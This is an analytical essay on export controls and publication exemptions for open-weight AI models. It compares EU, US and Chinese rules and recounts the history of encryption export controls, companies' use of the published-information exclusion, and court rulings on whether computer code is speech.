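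Some critics think the exemption also undermines its own aim. Many of the best open models are Chinese, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that the exemption could give Chinese companies a "boost" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). The government can still restrict them in other ways. Axios reports that the administration considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department also considered adding Chinese developers to the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that Americans may not supply without a license. In July, an official quoted in Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open source AI models* left room for further action. The exemption from review therefore protects American open models better than Chinese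 ones.

### China's draft export rules

On October 16, 2026, the Chinese government proposed its own controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. Other open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

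The Chinese draft's exemption resembles the American exclusion for published information, but it covers only technology that is already public, whereas BIS also excludes the act of publication. The promise of simplified licensing suggests that a company releasing a listed model for the first time might still need permission, even if the government usually granted it. If so, Chinese officials could stop a release, while American officials would have to change their rules to do so.

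The two governments also treat hosted models differently. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not foreigners' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. In June the US Commerce Department controlled foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's hosted models, although it had no listed control on published weights.

The draft already affects exporters. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that they must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. If this makes Chinese companies slower to release their best models, the American exemption will be less relevant to competition from China than its supporters expected.

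### Proposals in Congress

Three proposals in Congress would replace the voluntary review with law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had passed by early December. Lori Trahan, who sponsors the FRONTIER Act, told Nolan that oversight of AI "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned" (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026).

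The government can effectively block an open-weight model only before its release. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to guaranteeing that power, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. For open weights, this would be a license to publish, which neither BIS's rule on published information nor Executive Order 14409 requires. Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Its coverage depends on spending, so publishing a model's weights would not by itself exempt a developer.

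The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. Its effect on open models would depend largely on how long that liability lasts. A developer liable for every later version would be responsible for strangers' modified copies that it could neither see nor correct, but if liability ended at publication, a developer could escape it by giving the model away. One compromise would be to hold the developer liable for harm caused by the original model and the person who modified it liable for harm caused by the changes, but it can be hard to prove which of them caused the harm.

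Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reported that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers in December to preserve access to open-weight models and stressed their lower costs. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, including an open one, but wants disclosure and court review whenever that happens, which would at least let open developers see the rule they were accused of breaking.

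### One release under the different rules

Suppose an American company trains a language model with 3 × 10^26 operations in 2027 and posts the weights for anyone to download, including people in Europe. The license is free, but companies with more than 500 million monthly users need a separate agreement to use the model.

In the EU, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed 10^25 operations. Developers plan training runs this large in advance, so the notice will usually be due before training ends and perhaps before it begins. At 30 times the threshold, the company would find it very hard to show that the model was not among the most advanced. The model therefore has systemic risk, and the company has all the documentation and safety duties even though it gives the weights away.

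The user threshold in the license would disqualify the model anyway. If the separate agreement costs money, the Commission would also regard the model as monetized. To get the exemption, the company would have to remove the user threshold and also train a smaller model, for example with 3 × 10^24 operations, because the current model would still have systemic risk under a new license.

The company could keep the model off the EU market instead. The Commission does not treat a developer as the provider if the developer clearly excludes the model's distribution and use in the EU. A business that then built the model into a product for Europeans would become the provider and take on the duties, although it might know little about how the developer trained the model.

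Under the EAR, the model is probably "published," because almost anyone can download it and pass it on. The company's best argument is that the threshold limits who may use the model, and BIS does not treat limits on use as limits on dissemination. But a license like this may give large companies no rights at all, not even the right to share copies. BIS could then say that some members of the public are not free to pass the model on. Its guidance doesn't address a license that excludes only a few very large companies.

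That question matters little in practice while the control list has no entry for model weights, but it would become important if BIS reinstated its old control or sent the company a letter like the one Anthropic received.

The same license thus fails the European test and probably passes the American one, because the tests have different purposes. The Commission wants other businesses to be free to build on the model, so it objects to a term that shuts out a large competitor. BIS cares whether the information is still secret, and a foreign army can download the model even if the license excludes large companies.

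The model's status under the American review is less certain because the framework covers "closed-source" models and the White House has not published a definition of that term. A model with public weights and a restrictive license is not open source in the usual sense, but officials seem to have intended to exempt open-weight models too. California's SB 53 is the simplest to apply. It covers the company because the company trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, whether or not it publishes the weights.

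## How companies used the exclusions

A developer can choose a license, a place of business or a way of releasing its work to qualify for an exemption. American software companies did this in the 1990s with the export exclusion for published information, and officials complained that the companies were defeating the controls. Critics have since made similar complaints about open chip designs and university research.

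Whether people exploited the exclusions depends on what they did. Some did what the drafters meant to exempt, such as publishing a paper. Some restructured, openly changing how they published or where they worked so that a rule would treat them better. Others falsely told the government that they met the conditions. Restructuring is legal, but it can weaken a control as much as false claims do.

### PGP's source code on paper

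Encryption software scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the end of 1996, the State Department controlled most of it as a munition under the ITAR. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) explains that a seller needed an individual license naming the product and the customer, which could take weeks or months. Diffie and Landau both worked at Sun Microsystems, a computer company with an interest in looser rules. A 1992 deal gave faster approval to products with keys of up to 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the work of cracking a message, but a personal computer could crack one encrypted with a 40-bit key in a month or so.

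Philip Zimmermann's email program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), used much longer keys. It spread around the world on the internet, and a federal grand jury investigated whether Zimmermann had exported it illegally. The investigation ended in 1996 without charges or an explanation. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could read easily. According to Diffie and Landau, the government never challenged the book.

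Hortmann (1995), in *new source of PGP sourcecode*, described scanning the book at the University of Bremen to rebuild PGP version 2.6.1. The book's legal status was less certain at the time. Its foreword warned that it might not be exportable because the State Department had not ruled on which controls applied to it, but international distributors seemed to ignore the warning.

The next scanning project was much larger. The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* reports that in 1997 activists led by Ståle Schumacher bought the source code of PGP 5 in the United States, in 12 volumes totaling 6,000 pages, and took it to Norway. Schumacher said that Zimmermann and his company had no part in the scanning, but the books were easy to scan. A later edition was even easier because its format showed tabs as small triangles and a repair program corrected the scanner's mistakes.

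The typography is the best evidence that this was restructuring. Zimmermann said he released the code so that readers could check it for weaknesses, but they don't need a special mark for every tab to do that. Nobody made a false claim, though, since the books were on sale to the public and contained the real source code.

Exporting PGP on paper also did less to spread the program than its fame suggests. Before the scanning was finished, a copy of version 5 was already on a server in the Netherlands, presumably exported illegally, and foreigners who only wanted the program could get it there. The scanned version had a lawful origin, which mattered more to companies than to activists.

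### The 1996 carve-back for encryption

On December 30, 1996, the Commerce Department took over export control of all encryption except products made for military use. The EAR excluded published software, so the move could have freed any encryption program that its author posted online. In *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), Commerce's Bureau of Export Administration (later BIS) prevented this by keeping encryption software under the EAR "even when publicly available." Two weeks earlier, the agency had done the same for key escrow software, which lets a third party hold a copy of the user's key (Federal Register, 1996).

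The agency controlled encryption software for its "functional capacity to encrypt information," not for any ideas the code might convey. Exporters needed a license for every country except Canada and had to allow 40 days for a decision. They could not win relief by showing that foreigners already had similar products, because President Clinton had determined that exports might still do harm.

Printed books of encryption code remained outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), but the same code on a disk was subject to them. Posting the code online counted as an export unless the person posting it took adequate precautions against transfers abroad. The Bureau of Export Administration knew that printed code could be scanned, because it reserved the option of controlling code printed in scannable form. It had not done so by 2001, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's scope rules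 repeated the exemption for books.

Officials had considered the export of printed code and allowed it in writing, which weakens the complaint that people who printed code had found a loophole. Officials may have had little choice, since requiring a license for books would have been hard to defend under the First Amendment, and Karn, Bernstein and Junger were already challenging the controls in court.

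Companies soon used the gap commercially. The Los Angeles Times' *Network Associates Crafts Overseas Deal to Sell Encryption* describes a 1998 arrangement by Network Associates, which had bought Zimmermann's company the year before. A Swiss firm, cnlab Software, developed a product from the published PGP source code, and Network Associates' European subsidiary licensed it and prepared to sell it overseas.

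William Reinsch, the undersecretary of commerce in charge of export controls, said the plan "flies in the face of what we are trying to accomplish internationally." But he conceded that Network Associates was not technically in violation if it had supplied only published code. Investigators would check whether it had provided any other help. They could also pursue cnlab if its product derived substantially from American technology, though Reinsch admitted that this would be hard to prove and that a penalty would be hard to enforce abroad.

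The deal was restructuring, because Network Associates would have shipped its own program if there had been no export controls. Calling it a false claim would require evidence that the company secretly helped the Swiss programmers, and Reinsch offered none.

### Encryption developed or bought abroad

A company could also keep American technology and American staff out of a product. This tactic relied on the fact that US rules do not cover everything a foreign subsidiary makes, not on the exclusion for published information. The 1996 rule limited it by prohibiting unlicensed technical assistance to foreigners making encryption. An American company could buy a foreign encryption product, but its engineers in California could not help improve it without a license.

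RSA Data Security, a leading encryption company, followed this model in Australia. According to American Banker's *Australia Deal Sets Stage for RSA Encryption Parley*, RSA spent months negotiating with the Commerce Department before it announced its Brisbane subsidiary in January 1999. It hired Eric Young and Tim Hudson, who had written a free encryption package called SSLeay, and based its new product on their work. The product could use keys of any length, as long as it contained no US technology and no US employees worked on it.

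RSA restructured with the regulator's knowledge, so the move is hard to call evasion. It may also have given RSA less freedom than the company advertised. In a mailing-list post, Vin quotes Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency (NSA), who advised readers to take the announcement "with a grain of salt" because Australia had its own encryption export controls.

RSA had already formed a Japanese subsidiary outside the US encryption rules, according to Computerwoche's *Porn out encryption in*. Schneier's *International Cryptography* lists other American companies that bought foreign encryption makers or products. For example, Cylink acquired Algorithmic Research, and Entegrity Solutions acquired the Swedish company COST. RSA's ban on American staff shows that export law was its motive, but a purchase alone does not show this, since some of these buyers may have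 wanted good engineers.

The industry argued that controls were pushing the whole encryption business overseas. Hoffman, Balenson et al. (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, counted 805 foreign products from 35 countries, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used strong encryption. They also repeat the story of Brokat, a German company that grew to 250 employees in four years after offering banks stronger encryption than American browsers provided.

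Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the survey, and two of the five researchers worked for a division of Network Associates. The researchers found products mainly through web searches and a public call for information, and they counted products without measuring sales. Their figures are good evidence that foreigners could buy strong encryption elsewhere, but weak evidence that US rules caused the growth, which also reflected the spread of the internet. In a 1996 study that Hoffman and colleagues cite, the Commerce Department and the NSA found that American software still dominated world markets, but accepted that the controls might have discouraged American companies from adding stronger security.

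### Notice in place of a license

In January 2000 the government stopped requiring a license for most public encryption source code. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), anyone could export it without prior review by sending the agency its web address or a copy. The code had to be publicly available, and its author could not demand a license fee or royalty from people who sold products made with it. Ordinary copyright did not count as such a demand. (A parallel provision let companies export public source code on notice even if they did charge royalties.)

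In 1999, a programmer who wanted to post an encryption library publicly had to apply for a license and wait, and the agency could refuse. A year later, the programmer only had to notify the government by emailing it the web address, and could post the code the same afternoon. FindLaw's *Problems Remain with New Rules Liberalizing Export of Software Products* notes that the notice could apparently go out at the same time as the first export. Most other strong encryption products still needed a technical review.

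The 2000 rule also removed several risks for the person posting the code. The agency would not treat a public posting as proof that the author knew of a prohibited export, so the author did not have to screen downloads by country. Authors could help foreigners work with the code. Only the initial export required a notice, so later users did not have to send one. Deliberately sending the code to an embargoed country remained illegal.

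The government gave up the power to stop a release. In return it got a list of public encryption projects and a chance to read their code on the day of release. It also kept public encryption formally under the EAR, through a license exception, so it could tighten the terms later without having to extend the regulations' scope.

Diffie and Landau doubted that the list was worth much. They argued that the rules served American signals intelligence agencies, which presumably watched the web anyway. They also thought the notice requirement might still be an unconstitutional prior restraint. Their first argument is persuasive for famous projects. But an email with the address of an obscure program on a university server could save an analyst some searching, if the program's author knew about the rule and obeyed it.

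Use of the book exemption was only a small part of why the government relaxed its encryption controls. Diffie and Landau put more weight on the internet, the military's wish to buy secure commercial software, and open-source development. Because scattered programmers share and change open-source code, a licensing system designed for packaged products had no obvious company to hold responsible. Few people who posted encryption code had complied with the rules. A bill to loosen the controls had also passed five House committees. Muffett, in *The PGPi scanning project*, quotes Ian Grigg's less triumphant view that the release of open encryption was "a tactical withdrawal" from ground the government could not hold.

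The remaining controls shrank in stages. The 2000 rule covered source code, so people still had to work out the status of programs compiled from it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011) removed many of those programs from the EAR. BIS reasoned that keeping jurisdiction over programs anyone could download without restriction served no purpose.

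The notice requirement could still affect programmers who had never heard of it. Kelley Drye's *BIS eliminates most reporting requirements for open source and mass market encryption* explains that before 2021, code posted online often remained subject to the EAR until its programmer sent a notification email. Two identical programs on the same website could therefore have a different legal status because one programmer had forgotten the email. Publishing that program, otherwise lawful, could then be a violation even though the code was no more dangerous.

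In March 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Export Administration Regulations* (2021) stopped requiring notice for public source code unless it uses "non-standard cryptography," roughly, proprietary or unpublished methods that no recognized standards body has approved. BIS estimated that this would cut notices by 80 percent. The remaining notices go to BIS and to a coordinator at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the NSA is based. An author who sends a web address must write again only if the address changes, but one who sends a copy of the code must send a new one whenever the encryption functions change.

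The 2021 rule ended routine notices about standard methods, which any specialist can study in the published standard, but kept the notices about unfamiliar ones. This suggests that officials had found the notices about unfamiliar methods more useful.

### RISC-V

RISC-V is an instruction set, the list of basic commands a processor can carry out. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began it in 2010 and published it for anyone to use free of charge. Chip designers who use the main alternatives need permission from a company such as Arm or, in practice, have to buy processors from Intel or AMD. The EAR does not cover the RISC-V specification, because it is published technology, but it does cover finished chips and confidential designs based on the specification.

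In 2019 the foundation that maintains the specification announced it would move from Delaware to Switzerland, and it completed the move in 2020. Its chief executive, Calista Redmond, said members around the world worried about political disruption, although the foundation had not faced any restrictions. Reinsch, who had left government by then, told Reuters that the lesson for Washington was that companies could move overseas if its restrictions were too tight.

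The foundation restructured as a precaution, and its move from Delaware to Switzerland changed little under export law. The specification was already excluded before the move. American members still had to obey US law afterward, and Swiss ownership of the instruction set did not make a confidential American chip design exportable. The move mainly reassured foreign members, who feared that a future order might cut them off from decisions about the standard.

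Chinese companies and institutes have adopted RISC-V enthusiastically. Alibaba designs processors with it, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences has developed XiangShan, an open high-performance design. In 2023, several members of Congress from both parties asked the Biden administration to act. Michael McCaul, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused the Chinese Communist Party of abusing RISC-V to get around American dominance in chip design. Mike Gallagher, chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, wanted to require Americans to get an export license before working with Chinese organizations on RISC-V. The Commerce Department told lawmakers in April 2024 that it was reviewing the risks.

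Redmond replied that RISC-V was an open standard like Ethernet, and that American companies would lose access to markets and talent if it were restricted. She had an obvious interest in saying so, but her point is hard to answer because China already has the specification, so a license rule would mostly remove Americans from meetings that Chinese engineers would still attend. Gallagher's proposal makes more sense for private engineering help than for the standard itself. The EAR already cover such help if it involves controlled technology that nobody has published.

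The specification's publishers invited everyone to use it. Chinese companies that do so are making no false claims and did not have to restructure anything. The lawmakers' real objection is that the publishers opened the specification to everyone.

### Huawei and technical standards

Companies that write technical standards together had the opposite problem, because they could not tell whether their ordinary work was still allowed. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, on the Entity List, so Americans needed a license to give it any technology subject to the EAR. Huawei was a major participant in the bodies that write mobile network standards, so an American engineer who explained an unpublished idea at one of their meetings might be exporting it to Huawei.

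A finished standard is usually public, but some of the meetings that produce it are open only to members, and engineers may discuss technical details that never reach the final document. It was therefore unclear how far the exclusion for published information covered these discussions. Some American companies told their engineers to say less or stay away, while Huawei's engineers could keep attending.

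The confusion spread to scientific publishing. Within weeks of the listing, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals. It reversed the decision a few days later, after the Commerce Department clarified that they could take part.

In June 2020, BIS let companies release to Huawei, without a license, technology subject to the lightest controls if they did so to develop or revise a standard. But other Chinese organizations on the Entity List attended the same meetings, so companies still had to worry about releasing technology to them. In September 2022, BIS extended the permission to everyone on the list and added software and some encryption technology.

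Standards participants had used the exclusion less than they were entitled to. BIS took more than three years to fix this, although the government had wanted American companies at standards meetings all along. BIS authorized sharing the technology for standards work but kept it under the EAR, so an engineer who shares it for another purpose can still need a license.

### Joint research with Chinese institutions

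Congressional investigators have accused universities of letting Chinese military institutions benefit from US taxpayer-funded research. In September 2024 the Select Committee on the CCP and the House education committee reported that nearly 9,000 papers from the previous decade acknowledged funding from the Pentagon or US intelligence agencies and had coauthors at Chinese institutions. More than 2,000 of the Pentagon-funded papers had coauthors in China's defense research and industrial base.

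Two 2025 reports from the Select Committee covered papers published between June 2023 and June 2025. One identified more than 1,400 papers from Pentagon-funded projects with Chinese partners and valued the projects at over $2.5 billion. The other found about 4,300 papers connected to Energy Department funding. In each report, about half or more of the papers involved partners tied to China's defense sector.

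The investigators built these counts from the funding sources and author employers in published papers. Anyone can check this method, and it captures collaborations that universities might not have reported. However, it provides weak evidence of damage, because a paper with a Chinese coauthor may contain nothing of military value. The $2.5 billion is the value of whole projects, not the amount of money sent to China. A paper can also acknowledge several grants because its authors brought separate funding.

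The method also finds only the work that best fits the research exclusion, because a secret transfer would leave no joint paper and a published paper is evidence that its results were meant to be open. The exclusion can apply even to work with a blacklisted partner, such as Georgia Tech's research on graphene electronics with Tianjin University. Commerce put Tianjin on the Entity List in 2020, but that listing restricts only items subject to the EAR, and the results of fundamental research are not subject to it.

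Georgia Tech defended the work on those grounds. But in 2024 it announced that it would end its partnership with Tianjin and withdraw from their joint institute in Shenzhen, because the listing had made the relationship untenable. Berkeley also began leaving a joint institute in Shenzhen. It said its researchers did only work whose results were openly shared worldwide, and that it knew of no research there for any other purpose.

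On the evidence in these reports, most of the papers were a permitted use of the exclusion. The reports do not show that universities generally restructured projects to qualify. Proving a false claim would take evidence that a list of papers cannot provide, such as a hidden contract restriction. Prosecutors had that kind of evidence against John Reece Roth. The reports raise a more serious concern about laboratory know-how, which had also worried the intelligence agencies in 1982.

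Universities have answered this objection less well, because the openness of the results does not address it. They can reply that American researchers also learn from Chinese laboratories. This is true in many fields, though a count of papers cannot measure that learning either. The Pentagon's 2026 review of foreign ties still led universities to end many collaborations.

### Lawful work that companies gave up

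Sun Microsystems abandoned an encryption deal that its lawyers considered legal. In May 1997 it announced that it would sell encryption software from Elvis+, a Russian company founded by scientists from the Soviet space program and about 10 percent owned by Sun. Distributors outside the United States would ship the software to foreign customers, so no American would handle it. *Sun's Crypto Deal With Russian Company is Clear Evidence* (1997), from the computer industry trade association CCIA, presented the deal as proof that the encryption policy was unworkable.

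The Commerce Department then reviewed whether Sun had given Elvis+ technical assistance. *Sun to hold Elvis+ export* (EKR, 1998) reproduces a Wall Street Journal article from nine months later, when the review was still open. Sun had planned to release the software in August 1997 but had held it back. A vice president, John McFarlane, said there were signs that officials had found nothing irregular. Sun's lawyers had advised that it needed no permission, but as a large supplier to the US government, the company felt it should be a "good citizen."

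An industry manager quoted in Mondaq's *Sun's Delivery Of Russian Crypto Is Delayed* said security specialists generally agreed with the lawyers that Sun was doing nothing illegal. While Sun waited, the executive in charge of the project resigned to start a company in Europe with the founder of Elvis+. The new company took on much of the Elvis+ development team, so the software's developers stayed in the market while the delay kept Sun out.

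An open inquiry was enough to stop a company with government contracts to protect, whether or not Commerce finished its review or proved its reading of the rule correct. A small firm without such contracts might have gone ahead, so the uncertainty put the most pressure on the companies that were already trying hardest to comply.

Export controls also weakened the encryption in products that Americans bought at home, although no rule limited encryption inside the United States. Diffie and Landau note that a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Selling a strong version in the United States and a weak one elsewhere was expensive, and it made it obvious to foreign customers that they were getting the weaker product. Many companies therefore sold everyone the weak version.

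Over-compliance is hard to count because it leaves few records. An official can cite a joint paper or a printed book in a report, but usually not a product that lawyers cancelled or a talk that an engineer decided not to give. Public debate about the exclusions is therefore likely to overstate abuse relative to lost work.

### What better wording could have prevented

Companies could export encryption code on paper because the rules controlled electronic files but not print, even though a scanner could turn print into an electronic file. The agency could have controlled scannable print too, but it would then have had to require licenses for books and would probably have lost in court. BIS made a similar distinction in 2020, when it controlled machine-ready gun files on the internet but not printed ones.

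Closing that gap would have stopped Network Associates and other companies that followed the rules carefully, but not whoever put PGP 5 on a Dutch server, who had apparently ignored a rule that was already clear. A tighter definition of "published" also could not have prevented foreign programmers from writing their own encryption, or Chinese engineers from using a chip specification they already had.

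The uncertainty about technical assistance and standards meetings was easier to fix, and the government would have given up little by fixing it. BIS eventually told companies what they could say in standards meetings with Huawei, and it could have done so in 2019. Sun likewise needed a definition of assistance and a deadline for the review. The vagueness of the exclusions seems to have hurt cautious companies more than it helped devious ones.

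The joint papers would still qualify under almost any redrafted exclusion that kept openness as the test, because the researchers did publish their work. To stop that work, the government had to make the test depend on who the partner was, as its funding rules now do.

False claims are a problem more for investigators than for drafters. The Bureau of Industry and Security charged Sun with exporting two servers to Egypt in December 1997 knowing that they were for the Egyptian army, and with submitting a falsified certificate in response to a subpoena. The rules already required a truthful answer. Clear conditions make lies easier to catch, and open-washing is harder to police than a forged certificate partly because the conditions for calling a model open are less clear.

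## Court rulings on computer code as speech

Several programmers and professors sued over the encryption rules of the 1990s, which controlled source code on a disk but not in a printed book. They argued that code is speech, so the First Amendment protects it on a disk as much as on paper. Judges accepted part of the argument, but they struck down far fewer restrictions than the slogan "code is speech," which people often cite these cases to support, would suggest.

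### Coverage, scrutiny and prior restraint

Courts assess a free speech claim in two stages. They first decide whether the First Amendment covers the activity at all. It does not cover arson, even if the arsonist wants to make a political point. If the activity is covered, the court then decides whether the First Amendment protects it from the particular restriction. A street march is covered, for example, but a city can still forbid one at three in the morning. Judge Krause (2026) relies on this distinction in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* and calls coverage a "sometimes-implicit threshold inquiry." A ruling that code "is speech" usually means only that the claim passed the first stage.

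At the second stage, judges apply different levels of scrutiny. Strict scrutiny is mainly for laws that restrict speech because of its content. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and most laws fail this test. Intermediate scrutiny is for laws that have another purpose but incidentally restrict speech. It comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card in protest. Laws often pass this test, which requires them to serve an important government interest unrelated to suppressing expression and to restrict speech no more than that interest requires.

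A prior restraint is a rule that forbids speech unless the government permits it in advance. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints because the public never sees what the censor stopped. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Courts will uphold a licensing system for speech only if it has safeguards, such as a short deadline for the official to decide and prompt review by a judge.

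Export licensing did not reliably provide either safeguard. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) explains that courts almost never reviewed agency decisions in this area, so a constitutional claim was almost the only way for an exporter to get before a judge. This is partly why disputes over software classifications became First Amendment arguments.

### United States v. Edler

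The first important ruling concerned missile parts. Edler Industries, a California company, had a technique for wrapping tape into heat-resistant rocket components and agreed to share it with French aerospace firms. The State Department refused permission. Prosecutors charged that Edler went ahead anyway, and a jury convicted the company.

In 1978 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ordered a new trial. The arms export rules, read literally, could have covered a great deal of ordinary scientific exchange, so the court read them narrowly to avoid a conflict with the First Amendment. Under its reading, the rules covered only technical data that related significantly and directly to specific items on the Munitions List. If the information also had peaceful uses, the government had to prove that the exporter knew, or had reason to know, that the recipient wanted it for weapons. The court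 held that the law, read this way, controlled the conduct of helping foreigners get weapons and was constitutional.

Edler has never been overruled, though it interpreted a statute older than today's Arms Export Control Act. Its test works best for a company with a known customer, since someone who posts a file publicly has no particular recipient whose plans they could know.

In *The Current Legal Basis for Controls on the "Export" of Technical Information*, Justice Department lawyers Cinquegrana and Shepherd (1984) described both export regimes as limited to "development information," meaning data for making or using a product. They contrasted this with research information, which exists mainly to increase knowledge. They also saw a dilemma in sorting information by how close it was to production when the reason for controlling it was what an adversary could do with it. Encryption code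 made this dilemma worse, because a researcher's example could also be a finished product.

### Karn and the disk

Philip Karn, an engineer, tested the rules with Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which included printed source code for several encryption methods. In 1994 the State Department told him that the book was in the public domain and needed no license. When he then asked about a disk containing the same code, the department classified it as a defense article, so he could not export it without a license.

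Karn sued, and in 1996 a federal district court in Washington dismissed the case. The arms export statute barred judges from reviewing the classification. On the speech claim, the judge assumed that the First Amendment covered the code and applied intermediate scrutiny. The court upheld the rule because the government aimed to keep foreigners from hiding their communications from American intelligence, not to suppress ideas about cryptography.

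The government's best argument for treating the book and the disk differently is that the disk saves users from typing in the code and making errors, and a small error can ruin an encryption program. That would justify treating the disk as somewhat more dangerous, but it is a weak reason to treat the book as an unrestricted publication and the disk as a weapon.

Karn's case has little legal force because a district judge's opinion does not bind other courts, and the appeals court never ruled on the speech claim. It sent the case back in 1997, after control of encryption exports had moved to the Commerce Department. But five years after the judge's ruling, the court in a more important case used the same reasoning, accepting that the First Amendment covers code and then upholding the rule anyway.

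### Bernstein and the withdrawn opinion

Daniel Bernstein won more in court than any other challenger. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code with a paper explaining it. The State Department said he needed a license, and in 1995 he sued.

On August 25, 1997, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel held that the Commerce Department's encryption rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, she barred the government from enforcing them against Bernstein or anyone else who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program. Two weeks later she suspended the order while the government appealed.

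A Ninth Circuit panel agreed with her, two to one, on May 6, 1999. The majority's reasoning was narrower than people often remember. Krause recounts that it relied on evidence that cryptographers use source code to state hypotheses precisely, test them and let colleagues check the results. It acknowledged that some uses of source code would not be expressive, and it gave no opinion on object code because the record contained nothing about its expressive uses.

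The panel's judges disagreed about what source code is. Judge Bright, who joined the majority, wrote that source code also controls computers and that the First Amendment does not protect it "in that regard." Judge Nelson dissented, calling encryption source code a "building tool." In Nelson's view, academics could show each other the machine they had built, but its ultimate purpose was still to encrypt messages.

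The victory lasted less than five months. On September 30, 1999, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (Hug, 1999) withdrew the opinion and ordered a larger panel to rehear the case. In October the government asked the court to postpone the argument, according to a list of filings by EFF, a digital rights group. Commerce relaxed its rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place. Bernstein challenged the new rules too, but Judge Patel dismissed the case in 2003 because the government was not threatening to enforce them against Bernstein.

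As a result, no appeals court has issued a final decision in Bernstein's case. Lawyers can still cite the withdrawn opinion for its reasoning, and Krause calls it "illuminating," but no court has to follow it.

### Junger and the musical score

Peter Junger, who taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University, wanted to post encryption programs he had written to show students how computers work. He also worried that the export rules might prevent him from admitting foreign students to the class, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*. In 1997 he asked the Commerce Department to classify his materials, and it decided that four of his five programs were controlled. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a license, but he would need one for an electronic copy if it contained the controlled code.

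The district court ruled for the government, reasoning that the function of source code overshadows its expression. In April 2000 the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit reversed in *Junger v. Daley*. Chief Judge Martin (2000) compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The government did not dispute that programmers could use encryption code to convey ideas. Martin held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas about programming.

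The code's function still mattered, but only at the second stage, when a court would apply intermediate scrutiny. The government would then have to show that the harms it feared were real and that the rule would directly reduce them. Martin accepted that national security could outweigh the right to share code, but found that the record did not settle whether it did. Because Commerce had just changed its rules, the court sent the case back without applying the test, so that the district court could first decide whether Junger could still challenge the regulations as a whole.

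Junger won a ruling that the First Amendment protects source code, but the court did not rule that he could post any. The opinion still binds federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. It covers only source code and does not address programs in machine code.

The law professor Orin Kerr soon objected that this reasoning was too broad. As Krause summarizes his argument, almost any act can communicate something, so if that were enough for protection, the First Amendment would cover almost everything people do. Robbing a bank can teach bank robbery, and kicking someone in the shins conveys the concept of doing so, but nobody has a right to do either.

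This is a good objection to a rule that automatically covers all source code, but a weaker one to the result in Junger's own case. Unlike kicking, writing source code is a normal way for programmers to explain ideas to one another, and Junger was posting his programs for a class. The Bernstein panel had avoided Kerr's problem by asking how people in the field used the code.

A court can also answer Kerr at the second stage. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, points out that engineers can learn from a machine by taking it apart, yet the government can restrict the machine because of what it does. The government could not ban the machine because of what it communicates, for example by displaying a burning flag. On this view, courts could apply the First Amendment to code and still let the government control dangerous programs.

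### Corley and the DVD program

The Second Circuit considered whether computer code is speech in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Film studios had encrypted their DVDs to prevent copying, and programmers wrote DeCSS, a program to undo the encryption. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted the program's source and object code on the magazine's website. The studios sued under a 1998 copyright law that forbids distributing tools for bypassing such protections. A district judge ordered Corley to take the code down and to stop linking to other sites that had it.

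The appeals court sorted the ways a programmer can communicate through code by audience, according to Krause:

- To a computer: the First Amendment never protects this, because triggering a circuit is not speech.
- To an ordinary user of the program: it may protect this, depending on whether the program conveys something the user thinks about or just needs a click to run.
- To another programmer: it covers this, because a programmer can read the code and learn from it.

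The second category came from an earlier case, *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), about software that signaled when customers should trade currencies. The Second Circuit had refused to protect the software because its makers designed it to get customers to act without using their own judgment.

Corley's postings fell in the third category, and the court extended coverage to object code as well as source code, going further than Junger or even the withdrawn Bernstein opinion. But it upheld the order against him. The court applied intermediate scrutiny and found that the law targeted the program's capacity to make a computer decrypt a DVD, which is not speech.

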